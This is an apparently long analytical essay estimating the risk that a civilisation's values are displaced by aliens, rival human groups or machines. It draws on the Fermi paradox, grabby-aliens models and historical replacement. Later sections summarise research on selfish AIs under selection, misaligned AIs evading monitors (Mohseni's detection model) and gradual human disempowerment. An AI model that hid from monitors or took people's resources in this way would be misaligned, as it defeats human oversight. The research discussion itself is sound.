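History offers only weak evidence. The defender notes that today's most powerful societies are not the ones that try hardest to control their members' beliefs, which suggests that strict faithfulness has been a disadvantage. The critic calls this a contrived comparison, since human values are partly innate and people often flee governments that try to impose others. Machines would not need to be coerced into values their makers had built in. A commenter cites the human body as evidence that faithful copying can survive competition, because its tens of trillions of cells cooperate instead of each multiplying for itself. This control sometimes fails, as in cancer, but it works well enough for most people to live for decades.

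The disadvantage of preserving values also depends on where redesign happens. A probe that flies straight to a distant galaxy can keep one design for the whole journey, so its makers need to check it only once, before launch. The economy that built it might go through thousands of redesigns during the flight. If a civilisation wanted the probe to obey later orders from home, it would have to keep its own values intact through all of them.

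## Whether other civilisations exist and who would prevail

Expanding slowly does a civilisation no harm if nobody else is trying to reach the same galaxies. Aliens add to its risk of displacement only if some of them start close enough to meet it and are strong enough to keep or take part of what both want. Nobody has found any sign of aliens, so every estimate of their number relies on indirect arguments.

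In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, so even a small chance of intelligent life around each star seems to imply many civilisations, some of which should have had time to spread across the galaxy. The conflict between this expectation and the apparent absence of other civilisations is called the Fermi paradox.

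### Why best guesses mislead

Estimates of how many civilisations exist usually start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to give *N*, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that humans could detect. The factors are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

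Most users of the Drake equation enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use an invented example to show how misleading this can be. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if one repeatedly draws all nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

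Both methods give an average of 100 civilisations. In the random draws, a few combinations with thousands of civilisations raise the average. The median draw gives only about nine, and a few low factors together can easily bring the number below one.

Sandberg and colleagues randomly combined published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation. The average result was 53 million civilisations in the galaxy, but 30 per cent of the combinations gave an expected number below one. Ten per cent gave a number so low that humanity would probably be alone in the observable universe.

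They then replaced the published guesses with their own ranges. By far the widest was for the origin of life, because nobody knows how much suitable material young planets have or how often chemistry produces something that can evolve. They judged that this uncertainty spans at least 200 orders of magnitude and represented it with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With these ranges, they found a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 38 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe.

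The absence of any sign of aliens raises both figures, by an amount that depends on what one accepts as evidence.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 per cent | 38 per cent |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 sampled stars | 53 per cent | 39 per cent |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57 per cent | 42 per cent |
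| No galaxy found whose inhabitants use most of its starlight | 66 per cent | 54 per cent |
| No settlers have ever reached this part of the galaxy | 99.6 per cent | 85 per cent |

The apparent absence of settlers is strong evidence against other civilisations in the galaxy because most estimates put the time needed to settle the whole galaxy at around ten million years, a tiny part of its age. This evidence would be weaker if settlers could be nearby without anyone noticing.

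All these figures depend heavily on the width of the curve for the origin of life. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, Sandberg and colleagues find a 32 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we have seen no aliens. That would require life to start on fewer than roughly one habitable planet in 10<sup>23</sup>, and about a third of the curve lies below that point when its standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation were 10 orders of magnitude, only about 1 per cent would. The case for being alone therefore rests largely on ignorance of chemistry, and laboratory work showing how life begins could overturn it.

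The observable universe is about the right region to search for competitors. A probe that left today could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, so two civilisations that start today can meet only if they are less than about 33 billion light years apart. The observable universe extends somewhat farther, about 46 billion light years in every direction. But the Drake equation counts only civilisations that exist now, so it omits rivals that could start later.

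### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which timing is central. It defines a grabby civilisation as one that expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it.

The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Evolution may have had to pass several hard steps, each so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than a planet's lifetime. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most advanced life should appear around old, dim stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues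 calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" suggests that grabby civilisations set a deadline for others to appear. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that finds it empty must have arrived before then, however long dim stars keep shining.

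The model has three parameters. One is the power *n*, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from Earth's history. If a planet completes all its hard steps in time, each step and the time left over at the end take, on average, equal shares of the available period. Earth's period is about 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of those remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which suggests about four steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. They use six as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

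Another parameter sets how often grabby civilisations begin. To estimate it, they treat today as a typical date for one to begin, because humanity has some chance of founding one within the next ten million years. They argue that the date is informative even if humanity never founds one, just as a traveller who can tell that they could jump 1.3 metres on a strange planet learns something about its gravity without jumping.

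The last parameter is the speed of expansion. If grabby civilisations spread slowly, many would appear as patches in the sky larger than the full Moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they have already taken almost every place from which they could be seen, so observers who still have their own planet should see none of them. Since humans see none, the model implies that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

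On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) rounds this to about a billion years. Civilisations that never expand could be more common, but we should not expect even one in the Milky Way's past unless fewer than about one civilisation in 10,000 becomes grabby. A rate that low would suggest that humanity is unlikely to expand either.

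Hanson and colleagues do not predict what happens after two grabby civilisations meet. To calculate final territory, they assume for simplicity that both stop there and keep what they have. Their model can therefore be used to estimate how many competitors there are, but not who would win.

### Doubts about the model

The model's estimate of expansion speed depends on the assumption that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread with little visible effect, which would make an empty-looking sky much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues also allow that expansion might cause only subtle changes, in which case they expect it to be slower and suggest that astronomers look for long circular arcs where one region borders another.

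Humanity's early arrival is also less puzzling if planets around dim stars are unsuitable for advanced life. Many of these planets keep one side permanently facing their star, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. If advanced life requires six hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity would be among roughly the earliest tenth of civilisations, which is not very surprising. Hanson and colleagues answer that this assumes advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. For example, many planets are covered by oceans, where most of these problems would barely affect life.

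Carlsmith distrusts the model because he finds its reasoning "fancy", and he guesses that life is very rare. His guess needs fewer assumptions to explain why we see no aliens, but it doesn't explain why humanity appeared so early. How much weight that early date deserves depends on whether dim stars could have hosted civilisations, and nobody has yet found life around one.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

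Estimates of how many aliens exist also depend on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they should reason as if they were randomly selected from all possible observers, which makes a universe more probable the more observers it contains.

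Suppose two theories are equally plausible, but one implies a thousand times as many civilisations in humanity's position as the other. The self-indication assumption makes that theory a thousand times more probable than the other. The assumption would therefore leave very little probability for the extremely lifeless universes that explain why *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds high chances that humanity is alone.

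The empty sky limits this effect, because a universe full of expanding civilisations has few empty places left. The astrophysicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord apply the self-indication assumption in this way in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021). They count only observers who, like humans, know that their civilisation is young, that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and that no expanding civilisation is in sight.

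In a simplified calculation, let *x* be the average number of civilisations whose expansion would by now have covered a given place if none blocked another. If they start at random, a fraction exp(−*x*) of space is still empty. Civilisations like humanity can arise only there, so their number is proportional to *x* × exp(−*x*), which is largest when *x* is 1. The self-indication assumption weights each possible universe by this number. If every order of magnitude for *x* was equally plausible beforehand, it favours a universe in which others already hold about 63 per cent of space. Without the assumption, the weight is just exp(−*x*), which is close to 1 for every small *x*, so the empty sky rules out crowded universes but not the possibility that humanity is entirely alone.

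*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* uses a fuller model and reaches a more extreme result. Under the self-indication assumption, other civilisations will on average have claimed about 95 per cent of the reachable universe before humanity's descendants get there. If humanity stayed at home, others would eventually take about 70 per cent of the remainder. A civilisation that counted the whole reachable universe as its future resources would then have an *r* of at least 95 per cent, but it could avoid almost none of that risk.

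The self-indication assumption has troubling consequences of its own. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* points out that if some civilisations grow to fill galaxies, most observers should belong to one of them, yet humans do not. Either almost no civilisation grows that large, or something is wrong with this way of reasoning. Olson and Ord avoid counting the inhabitants of vast future civilisations by considering only observers in humanity's position, but someone who rejects the assumption has no reason to use their method.

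Some writers try to avoid the dispute by asking which universe people should plan for. If many civilisations reason exactly as humans do, a human decision is in effect made by all of them, so it matters more than it would if there were only one such civilisation. This can favour planning for a crowded universe even if an empty one is more likely. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* uses this reasoning to support what it calls the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, that people should make decisions as if other civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity expands.

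Planning in this way can conflict with the self-indication assumption. A comment on the anthropic essay compares a theory in which life is certain to exist on Earth and nowhere else with one in which each planet has a 50% chance of life. The self-indication assumption favours the first theory by two to one, because that theory guarantees life on Earth. Someone who cares about the total effect of all similar decisions should instead plan for the second, in which half of all planets have life.

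Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* works through all three approaches and notes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly used the self-sampling assumption. Specialists remain divided. Ord, who co-wrote both *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and the study based on the self-indication assumption, has said he thinks humanity is more likely to be alone in the part of the universe it can affect.

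### How much warning a civilisation would get

A civilisation could keep values that weaken it until a rival appears, as long as it sees the rival in time. Fast expansion makes this difficult, because the rival arrives soon after its own light. If it starts *D* light years away and spreads at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of space,

warning time in years = *D* × (1/*v* − 1)

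Suppose aliens start a billion light years from Earth and spread at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Light from the start of their expansion takes a billion years to reach Earth, and their frontier takes about 1.01 billion, so Earth gets about 10 million years of warning. When astronomers first see the expansion begin, the frontier has covered 99 per cent of the distance. If the aliens spread at half the speed of light, Earth would get a billion years of warning.

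If humanity were also spreading at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and had started at the same time, the two frontiers would meet after about 505 million years. Colonists at humanity's frontier would first see the aliens about 2.5 million years before the meeting. Earth would not see them for a billion years, about 495 million years after the frontiers had met.

The colonists would have ample time to build weapons, but they could not consult Earth in time, because sending a question and receiving the answer would take about a billion years. A civilisation that planned to change its values only when a rival appeared would therefore have to send its probes with instructions for that case, written without any knowledge of the rival. If aliens expanded quietly, even the colonists might get no warning.

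### Attack and defence

How much a slightly slower civilisation retains depends on whether it can keep its rival out, which depends on whether defence has the advantage over attack in space.

Distance favours the defender, because an attacker must carry its forces across the gap and stop them at the other end, while the defender's are already there. Suppose the attacker has perfect engines that turn matter entirely into energy, but can slow its ships only with rockets. Delivering each kilogram at rest then uses up at least 1/(1 − *v*) kilograms of matter at home, where *v* is the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, this comes to 100 kilograms.

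An attacker patient enough to travel at half the speed of light needs only 2 kilograms of matter for each kilogram it delivers, but it gives more warning. If it starts a million light years away, the defender has a million years to prepare after seeing the launch. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the defender has about 10,000 years. Cutting the warning by a factor of about a hundred therefore takes 50 times as much matter per kilogram delivered.

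High speed also makes ships vulnerable to collisions. A kilogram of gravel that hits a ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light releases as much energy as about 130 million tonnes of TNT, so a defender could do great damage by scattering debris in the ship's path. But an attacker that only wants to destroy a planet can crash an object into it at similar speed, and the planet can't dodge. A civilisation may therefore be able to defend itself well against conquest but poorly against destruction.

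Attackers can also choose where to strike, while a defender has to protect everything it values. Even if a power with 10,000 galaxies needed a hundred times as many resources as the defender to field each kilogram, it could still send a hundred galaxies' worth of force against a colony with one. A rival might instead try to convert distant colonists with messages, which don't require transporting any matter. Carlsmith notes that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. Local defences would also be useless against vacuum decay, if anyone can trigger it.

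These arguments don't yield a probability. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who estimated an 80 per cent chance of defence dominance and a 20 per cent expected loss offered both figures as personal judgements, without a calculation. The same commenter wanted serious safeguards while the matter remained uncertain. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defence, which surprises him. He also warns that holding off a power-maximiser may take a large arsenal, which would use up resources the defender wanted for something else.

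### Arriving first

The first civilisation to reach a region may never have to fight for it, because it can prevent rivals from arising there. Berezin (2018) argues in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* that the first civilisation to spread between the stars destroys all the others, perhaps without noticing them, as builders destroy an anthill. He suggests that humanity may see no other civilisations because it will be the one that destroys them, a future he considers worse than extinction.

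A head start helps less against rivals that have already begun to expand. Suppose a civilisation is surrounded by others a billion light years away, all spreading at nearly the speed of light. If it started 100 million years before its neighbours, it would reach about 550 million light years in each direction instead of 500 million. Its territory would be about a third larger, and it would have had longer to fortify most of that territory. In the grabby aliens model, too, the civilisations that start earliest tend to get the most galaxies.

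Inferior technology could cancel out the advantages of distance and an early start. The AI researcher Nate Soares imagined a humanity that could never build superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than any person. He estimated an 80 per cent chance that aliens, or machines they had built, would eventually overpower it. Evolved aliens accounted for 50 percentage points of that estimate, and machines whose makers had failed to give them the right goals accounted for the other 30.

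Soares called his figures rough and unstable, and they too are personal judgements. They are also hard to reconcile with the estimates of Sandberg and colleagues, who put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at 39 per cent or more. That leaves at most a 61 per cent chance that other civilisations exist there. Even if every alien civilisation were certain to find and defeat humanity, the risk could not reach 80 per cent unless many more civilisations started later.

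### Bargaining instead of conquest

Soares is much less worried about a humanity that has superintelligence and controls it. He expects such civilisations to have equally advanced technology when they meet, and no easy way to destroy each other, so both would gain more from trade than from a long war. This could hold even if one would gladly have killed the other when the other was weak.

Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two fully informed states should always prefer a settlement to a war. The settlement should give each side a share roughly equal to its chance of winning. Suppose two civilisations dispute 100 galaxies, each has an even chance of taking them all, and a war would destroy 20. Each can expect 40 galaxies from fighting, so both gain from any division that gives each more than 40.

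Such a settlement saves the 20 galaxies and removes the gamble, but otherwise it leaves the displacement risk unchanged. Tomasik accepts that bargains reflect power, however unfair that may seem. A civilisation weakened by its values would lose roughly as much by negotiating as by fighting.

A civilisation might lose less of what it cares about if it and its competitor want different things. Tomasik imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If victory is worth 100 to each side, defeat is worth nothing and the odds are even, each can expect 50 from fighting. But if the welfarists removed mainly the creatures that the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and left the large animals, each side might get 60. Similarly, a civilisation that valued variety might accept a few galaxies of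 every kind and leave the rest to a neighbour that cared only about quantity.

Some agents would still rather fight. Tomasik's example is an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To this agent, an even chance of getting all of an amount *M* of matter is worth *M*²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth only *M*²/4. He thinks such agents are rare. Mistakes may prevent compromise more often, since each side may overestimate its strength and has a reason to exaggerate it. Two evenly matched bull seals could divide a harem of 100 cows equally, yet they fight, perhaps because fighting is easier than judging who would win.

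Competition need not eliminate a willingness to bargain. Tomasik describes a game in which two aggressive players who meet lose 1 point each. Another type of player fights everyone except its own kind, with whom it shares the prize, and each gains 1 point. Once this type is common, newcomers who always fight or always yield do worse. The strategy works only if players can recognise their own kind, which may be very hard for two species that evolved separately.

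Distance is another obstacle. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Delegates from the edge would need 55 million years to arrive, even if they travelled as radio signals, and the congress's decisions would take as long to travel back. Such delays might be tolerable within a region that holds together for a trillion years. An offer and reply between two home worlds a billion light years apart would take two billion years, while their colonists were already facing each other at the border.

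The colonists would therefore have to negotiate for themselves. Rival groups from the same planet could agree on terms before any of them left, but a civilisation can't do this with aliens it hasn't yet discovered. It would have to decide before launch how much its probes could concede, and trust them to keep to that limit hundreds of millions of years later.

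## Rivals that arise from within

A civilisation that never meets aliens can still lose its resources to rivals from its own planet. This has happened many times on Earth, and in a few cases researchers have estimated how fast it happened. The winners were all human, so these cases are better evidence about human successors than about machines.

### Displacement in the past

Ancient DNA gives the most direct measurements. Geneticists compare DNA from old skeletons with that of earlier populations to estimate how much of a group's ancestry came from each. In *Massive migration from the steppe was a source for Indo-European languages in Europe*, Haak, Lazaridis and colleagues (2015) found that people buried in Germany with Corded Ware pottery got about three-quarters of their ancestry from herders of the eastern European steppe. In *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest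 Europe*, Olalde, Brace and colleagues (2018) estimated that newcomers replaced about 90 per cent of Britain's gene pool within a few hundred years.

The newcomers brought bell-shaped pots to Britain. Similar pots had also spread between Iberia and central Europe, but Olalde and colleagues found little sign that people had moved with them. The same change in pottery therefore accompanied a replacement of people in Britain but imitation between Iberia and central Europe.

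Part of an older culture can survive a large change in ancestry. *The genomic history of the Iberian Peninsula over the past 8000 years* (2019), also by Olalde and colleagues, reports that by about 2000 BC people with steppe ancestry had replaced 40 per cent of Iberia's ancestry and nearly all its Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son. Yet people in the western Pyrenees still speak Basque, which is unrelated to the languages that most researchers think steppe herders spread. The DNA does not show whether the local men died in wars or left fewer sons.

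Christianity took over the Roman Empire largely by converting its inhabitants. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number grew by 40 per cent a decade, roughly as fast as the Mormon church has grown. At that rate there would have been 6.3 million Christians by 300 and about 34 million by 350, more than half of an empire of 60 million people. Nobody counted Christians at the time, so the model shows only that steady growth could have produced a Christian majority.

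The historian Bart Ehrman argues in *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018) that growth must have been faster at first and slower later, and he puts the number of Christians in 300 at around 3 million. Halving the total changes the timing little. Growing from 1,000 to 3 million in the same period requires a rate of 36 per cent a decade, and at that rate Christians would have become a majority in about 375 instead of 346. The cause of the growth is harder to establish. Emperors gave the church money and legal privileges from 312 onwards, so the later growth reflects state power as well as persuasion.

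Rome's temples lost their public funding as Christianity displaced the older religion, but most families stayed where they were. Much of the older culture also survived among the Christians, who went on teaching Homer and Virgil and kept Roman law.

Languages are disappearing now, which makes their loss easier to study. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2022) compared 6,511 languages using 51 possible predictors of decline. Languages were more endangered in places with more roads and more years of schooling, but contact with other languages did not in itself increase the danger. The paper projected that the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, and that over 1,500 languages could disappear by 2100. Most of the speakers' descendants will presumably survive but speak other languages.

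A culture can also lose influence while it flourishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools let their artists make more elaborate traditional work, and digital media spread their knowledge more widely, but their cultures are marginal within the states around them.

### Why the past gives no single rate

These cases can be compared by how much faster the winners grew each year than the losers. In Stark's model the gap is at least 3.4 percentage points. If the newcomers to Britain went from 1 per cent of the population to 90 per cent in 400 years, the gap was about 1.7 points, although this counts later arrivals as growth. Languages are projected to disappear at a rate of about 0.3 per cent of those remaining each year. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that the pace of displacement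 can vary at least tenfold.

Estimates of how often new groups displace old ones depend largely on which cases are studied. Stark compared the early Christians with the Mormons, who also grew quickly, but many other sects founded in nineteenth-century America stayed small or vanished. A sample that included those sects would show much slower growth. Anyone who studies only famous displacements will similarly overestimate how often they happen.

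The result also depends on what one counts. Britain has had two nearly complete replacements of ancestry in the past 6,000 years. In the first, early farmers largely replaced the hunter-gatherers, as Brace and colleagues found in *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (2019). Two replacements in 6,000 years imply a chance of roughly 3 per cent a century. But the main religion of southern England has changed at least three times in the past 2,000 years, to Anglo-Saxon paganism, to Catholic Christianity and then to Protestantism. Counted this way, the chance is about 15 per cent a century.

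Neither ancestry nor official religion is a good measure of values. The people who replaced the first British farmers may have cared about their children and their dead much as those farmers did. Nobody wrote down what either group valued, and in other cases where written records exist, the winners often wrote or preserved them.

Past societies also could not copy their values exactly. Each generation learned from parents and teachers, and some of its values would have changed even without a rival. The historical rates therefore mix displacement with value drift. Machines might keep their values longer than any of these societies did if they had error-free copies of their instructions, or lose them sooner if they redesigned themselves every month.

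Displacement has happened to farmers, empires and small language communities, so it is hard to argue that it is a remote possibility. These cases are not enough to estimate its probability over the next thousand years, and they are an even weaker guide to rivals that do not share human biology.

### Selection among machines

Machines can take people's jobs without displacing their values, as when a parent has a machine for a night guard. Carlsmith extends this to a future in which everyone has an AI assistant that earns money and fights wars for them, and they spend the proceeds on whatever they love. He finds this picture strange and questionable in many ways, and it works only if the machines pursue their owners' goals.

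Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection could shape AI systems' goals whatever their designers intended. He thinks AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users want different systems, so there will be variation. Developers adapt or imitate earlier systems and reuse their training data, so new systems resemble old ones. Some systems attract more users and imitators than others. Software can go through many generations within one human generation, so selection could act quickly.

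Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Such systems can become common even if nobody wants them. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when this is profitable and safe. An AI deeply involved in a company's daily work is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive.

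Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, but Hendrycks argues that the causes of cooperation among animals would probably not protect people from machines. Animals help others that can return the favour, but people would have little to offer machines that outperformed them at everything. Animals also help their relatives, but machines would be more closely related to one another than to people. Cooperative groups can outcompete selfish ones, but a group of very capable machines would gain nothing by including humans. This fits Millidge's view that kindness is most likely to survive among agents of roughly equal power. Machines might therefore treat one another well and still take people's resources.

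Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent machines would be more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths favour human beings, and the machines act on them. A machine trying to maximise total pleasure might decide that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with machines that get more pleasure from the same resources.

The weakest step in the argument is from selection in general to selection for selfishness. Developers and customers decide which systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they can favour honest ones. Hendrycks answers that competition has already made developers give up some safety. The chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas later systems that learn for themselves perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers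 will sacrifice transparency for performance, but not that the later systems are more selfish.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how strict the breeders would have to be. In the model, aligned AIs, which share human goals to some degree, leave part of the resources to people. Misaligned ones leave nothing, and each type multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned AIs spread if

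chance of detection × share of resources lost when detected < share that aligned AIs leave to people

Suppose aligned AIs leave 10 per cent of their resources to people and misaligned AIs leave nothing. If monitors detect half of the misaligned AIs and take 30 per cent of the resources of each one they detect, misaligned AIs lose 15 per cent on average. This is more than aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs die out. If misaligned AIs become better at hiding and monitors detect only 30 per cent of them, their average loss falls to 9 per cent and they spread.

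The danger grows if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because monitoring gets worse as misaligned AIs become more common. With the original figures, misaligned AIs die out if they start as less than a third of the population, and take over if they start as more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

The model assumes that AIs multiply by keeping resources for themselves. Today an AI spreads mainly because customers pay its developer, so one that kept its earnings would probably lose its customers. The model better describes a later economy in which AIs control their own budgets and build their successors.

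AI developers already give AI models part of the work of building new systems. Anthropic says its Claude models now write most of the company's code, though writing code is not the same as choosing what a new system will value.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no machine seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Votes and purchases give people some deliberate control, but dependence on human work may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

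Most people can buy what they want because employers pay for their work. Labour has received about 60 per cent of national income in the United States for more than a century. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that do not, and workers will receive less money. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before AI agents acting alone.

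A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and to limit how badly it treats them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one that relies on oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. Machines could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Ideas have so far depended on people, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Ideas that spread among machines would not have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes acted as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave the same way.

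Fixing one of these systems may put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep their incomes but come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, while machines direct a growing share of the economy towards ends unrelated to people. This is Bostrom's slow shrinkage, and *r* could be close to 100 per cent without anyone going hungry. In the absolute case, machines outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

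### Whether people would lose control

Critics reply that people could live on their property instead of wages. If everyone's AI invested equally well and faithfully served its owner, human wealth could keep pace with the economy. Defenders point out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in several leading AI companies at the time of the debate. They add that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but would have nothing to fall back on in an economy that no longer needed their labour.

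The critics answer that restrictions on investment limit machines at least as much as people. They expect a few well-placed people to end up with most of the wealth, which would still displace everyone else's values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a personal guess that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The comparison is useful because adding all three risks together could easily count the same loss twice.

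*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to machines is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned machines might do more of what people want than people do themselves. Defenders of the disempowerment argument respond that a government's machines would serve the government as an institution, and that the people nominally in charge might come to approve whatever the machines proposed. They note that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend them.

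A critic objects that British kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and Parliament later replaced James II. To the critic, this suggests that rulers resist when they see they are losing power, and that machines would have to defeat them openly. But kings also gave up some powers without a fight, partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted.

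Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues leaves out political movements and social conflict. In that scenario, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and almost nothing counteracts them. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore provoke a major upheaval before machines had taken over much.

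This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. It is weaker evidence that people would keep control, because resistance in one country would not stop machines from taking over work in another. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to fall behind those who do not, the problem that led Bostrom to propose a singleton. Resistance would work better if it came early and spread widely, or if keeping people in charge put a country at little disadvantage.

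Mohseni asks how long people could rely on being useful. In the model, an AI that cared nothing for people would leave them better off than before AI only if

(1 − *θ*) + *γ* > *x*

Here *θ* is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people; *γ* is the damage people could do to it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output; and *x* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, so that *x* is a tenth, and people cannot harm the AI. If the AI would lose 20 per cent of its output without people, a bargain that benefits both is possible, though an AI with enough bargaining power might still leave people with less than they had before. If it would lose only 5 per cent, no such bargain is possible.

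Mohseni accepts that an AI that did not need people might still leave them alone if it had no use for anything they own, but an AI with open-ended goals would have a use for their land and energy. People were not hostile to horses and mules, yet the United States lost most of them after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

Some people would also have more leverage than others. If several groups can supply the same labour, they undercut one another until each receives no more than it would get without an agreement. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, could do well for much longer, and everyone else would then depend on its goodwill.

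Being better off than before AI is a low standard for a civilisation that cares about its share of the future. In the example above, people who kept a tenth of all resources would be as well off as before, while the other nine-tenths served the machines' goals. Whether this means an *r* of 90 per cent depends on whether people could ever have obtained those resources without the machines.

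## How the risk could be calculated, and why the result is unstable

Human successors, machines and aliens differ in how likely they are to exist, how soon a civilisation would meet them and how much they could take. It is therefore easier to estimate the displacement risk for one class of rival at a time, as a product of four factors:

*r* = P(a rival exists within reach) × P(contact while resources remain) × P(losing, given contact) × share then lost

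The first factor is the probability that at least one rival of this class exists, or will exist, close enough to matter. For breakaway groups this probability is near 1, since people with different values already share a planet. For aliens it could have almost any value, because humanity may well be alone.

A competitor can displace a civilisation's values only if the two meet before the civilisation has used its resources. Rivals on the same planet can hardly avoid meeting, but civilisations billions of light years apart might never meet.

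A civilisation can lose by being defeated in war, by slowly shrinking relative to a faster-growing competitor, or by having its own members converted to other values. The commenter who gave an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space in effect set this factor at 0.2 for aliens.

The last factor is the average fraction of its future resources that the civilisation forfeits when it loses, which may be a few border colonies or everything. This fraction depends on which resources are counted in the total. If the total includes every galaxy the civilisation could have reached in an empty universe, even a peaceful border with aliens is a loss, and the third factor is close to 1. If it includes only the galaxies the civilisation would reach first, a peaceful border is not a loss. Either total works as long as it is used for all four factors.

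### Three sets of inputs

The inputs below are invented for illustration. The last column shows how *r* changes when one factor moves from its middle value to its low or high value and the other three stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | *r* if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
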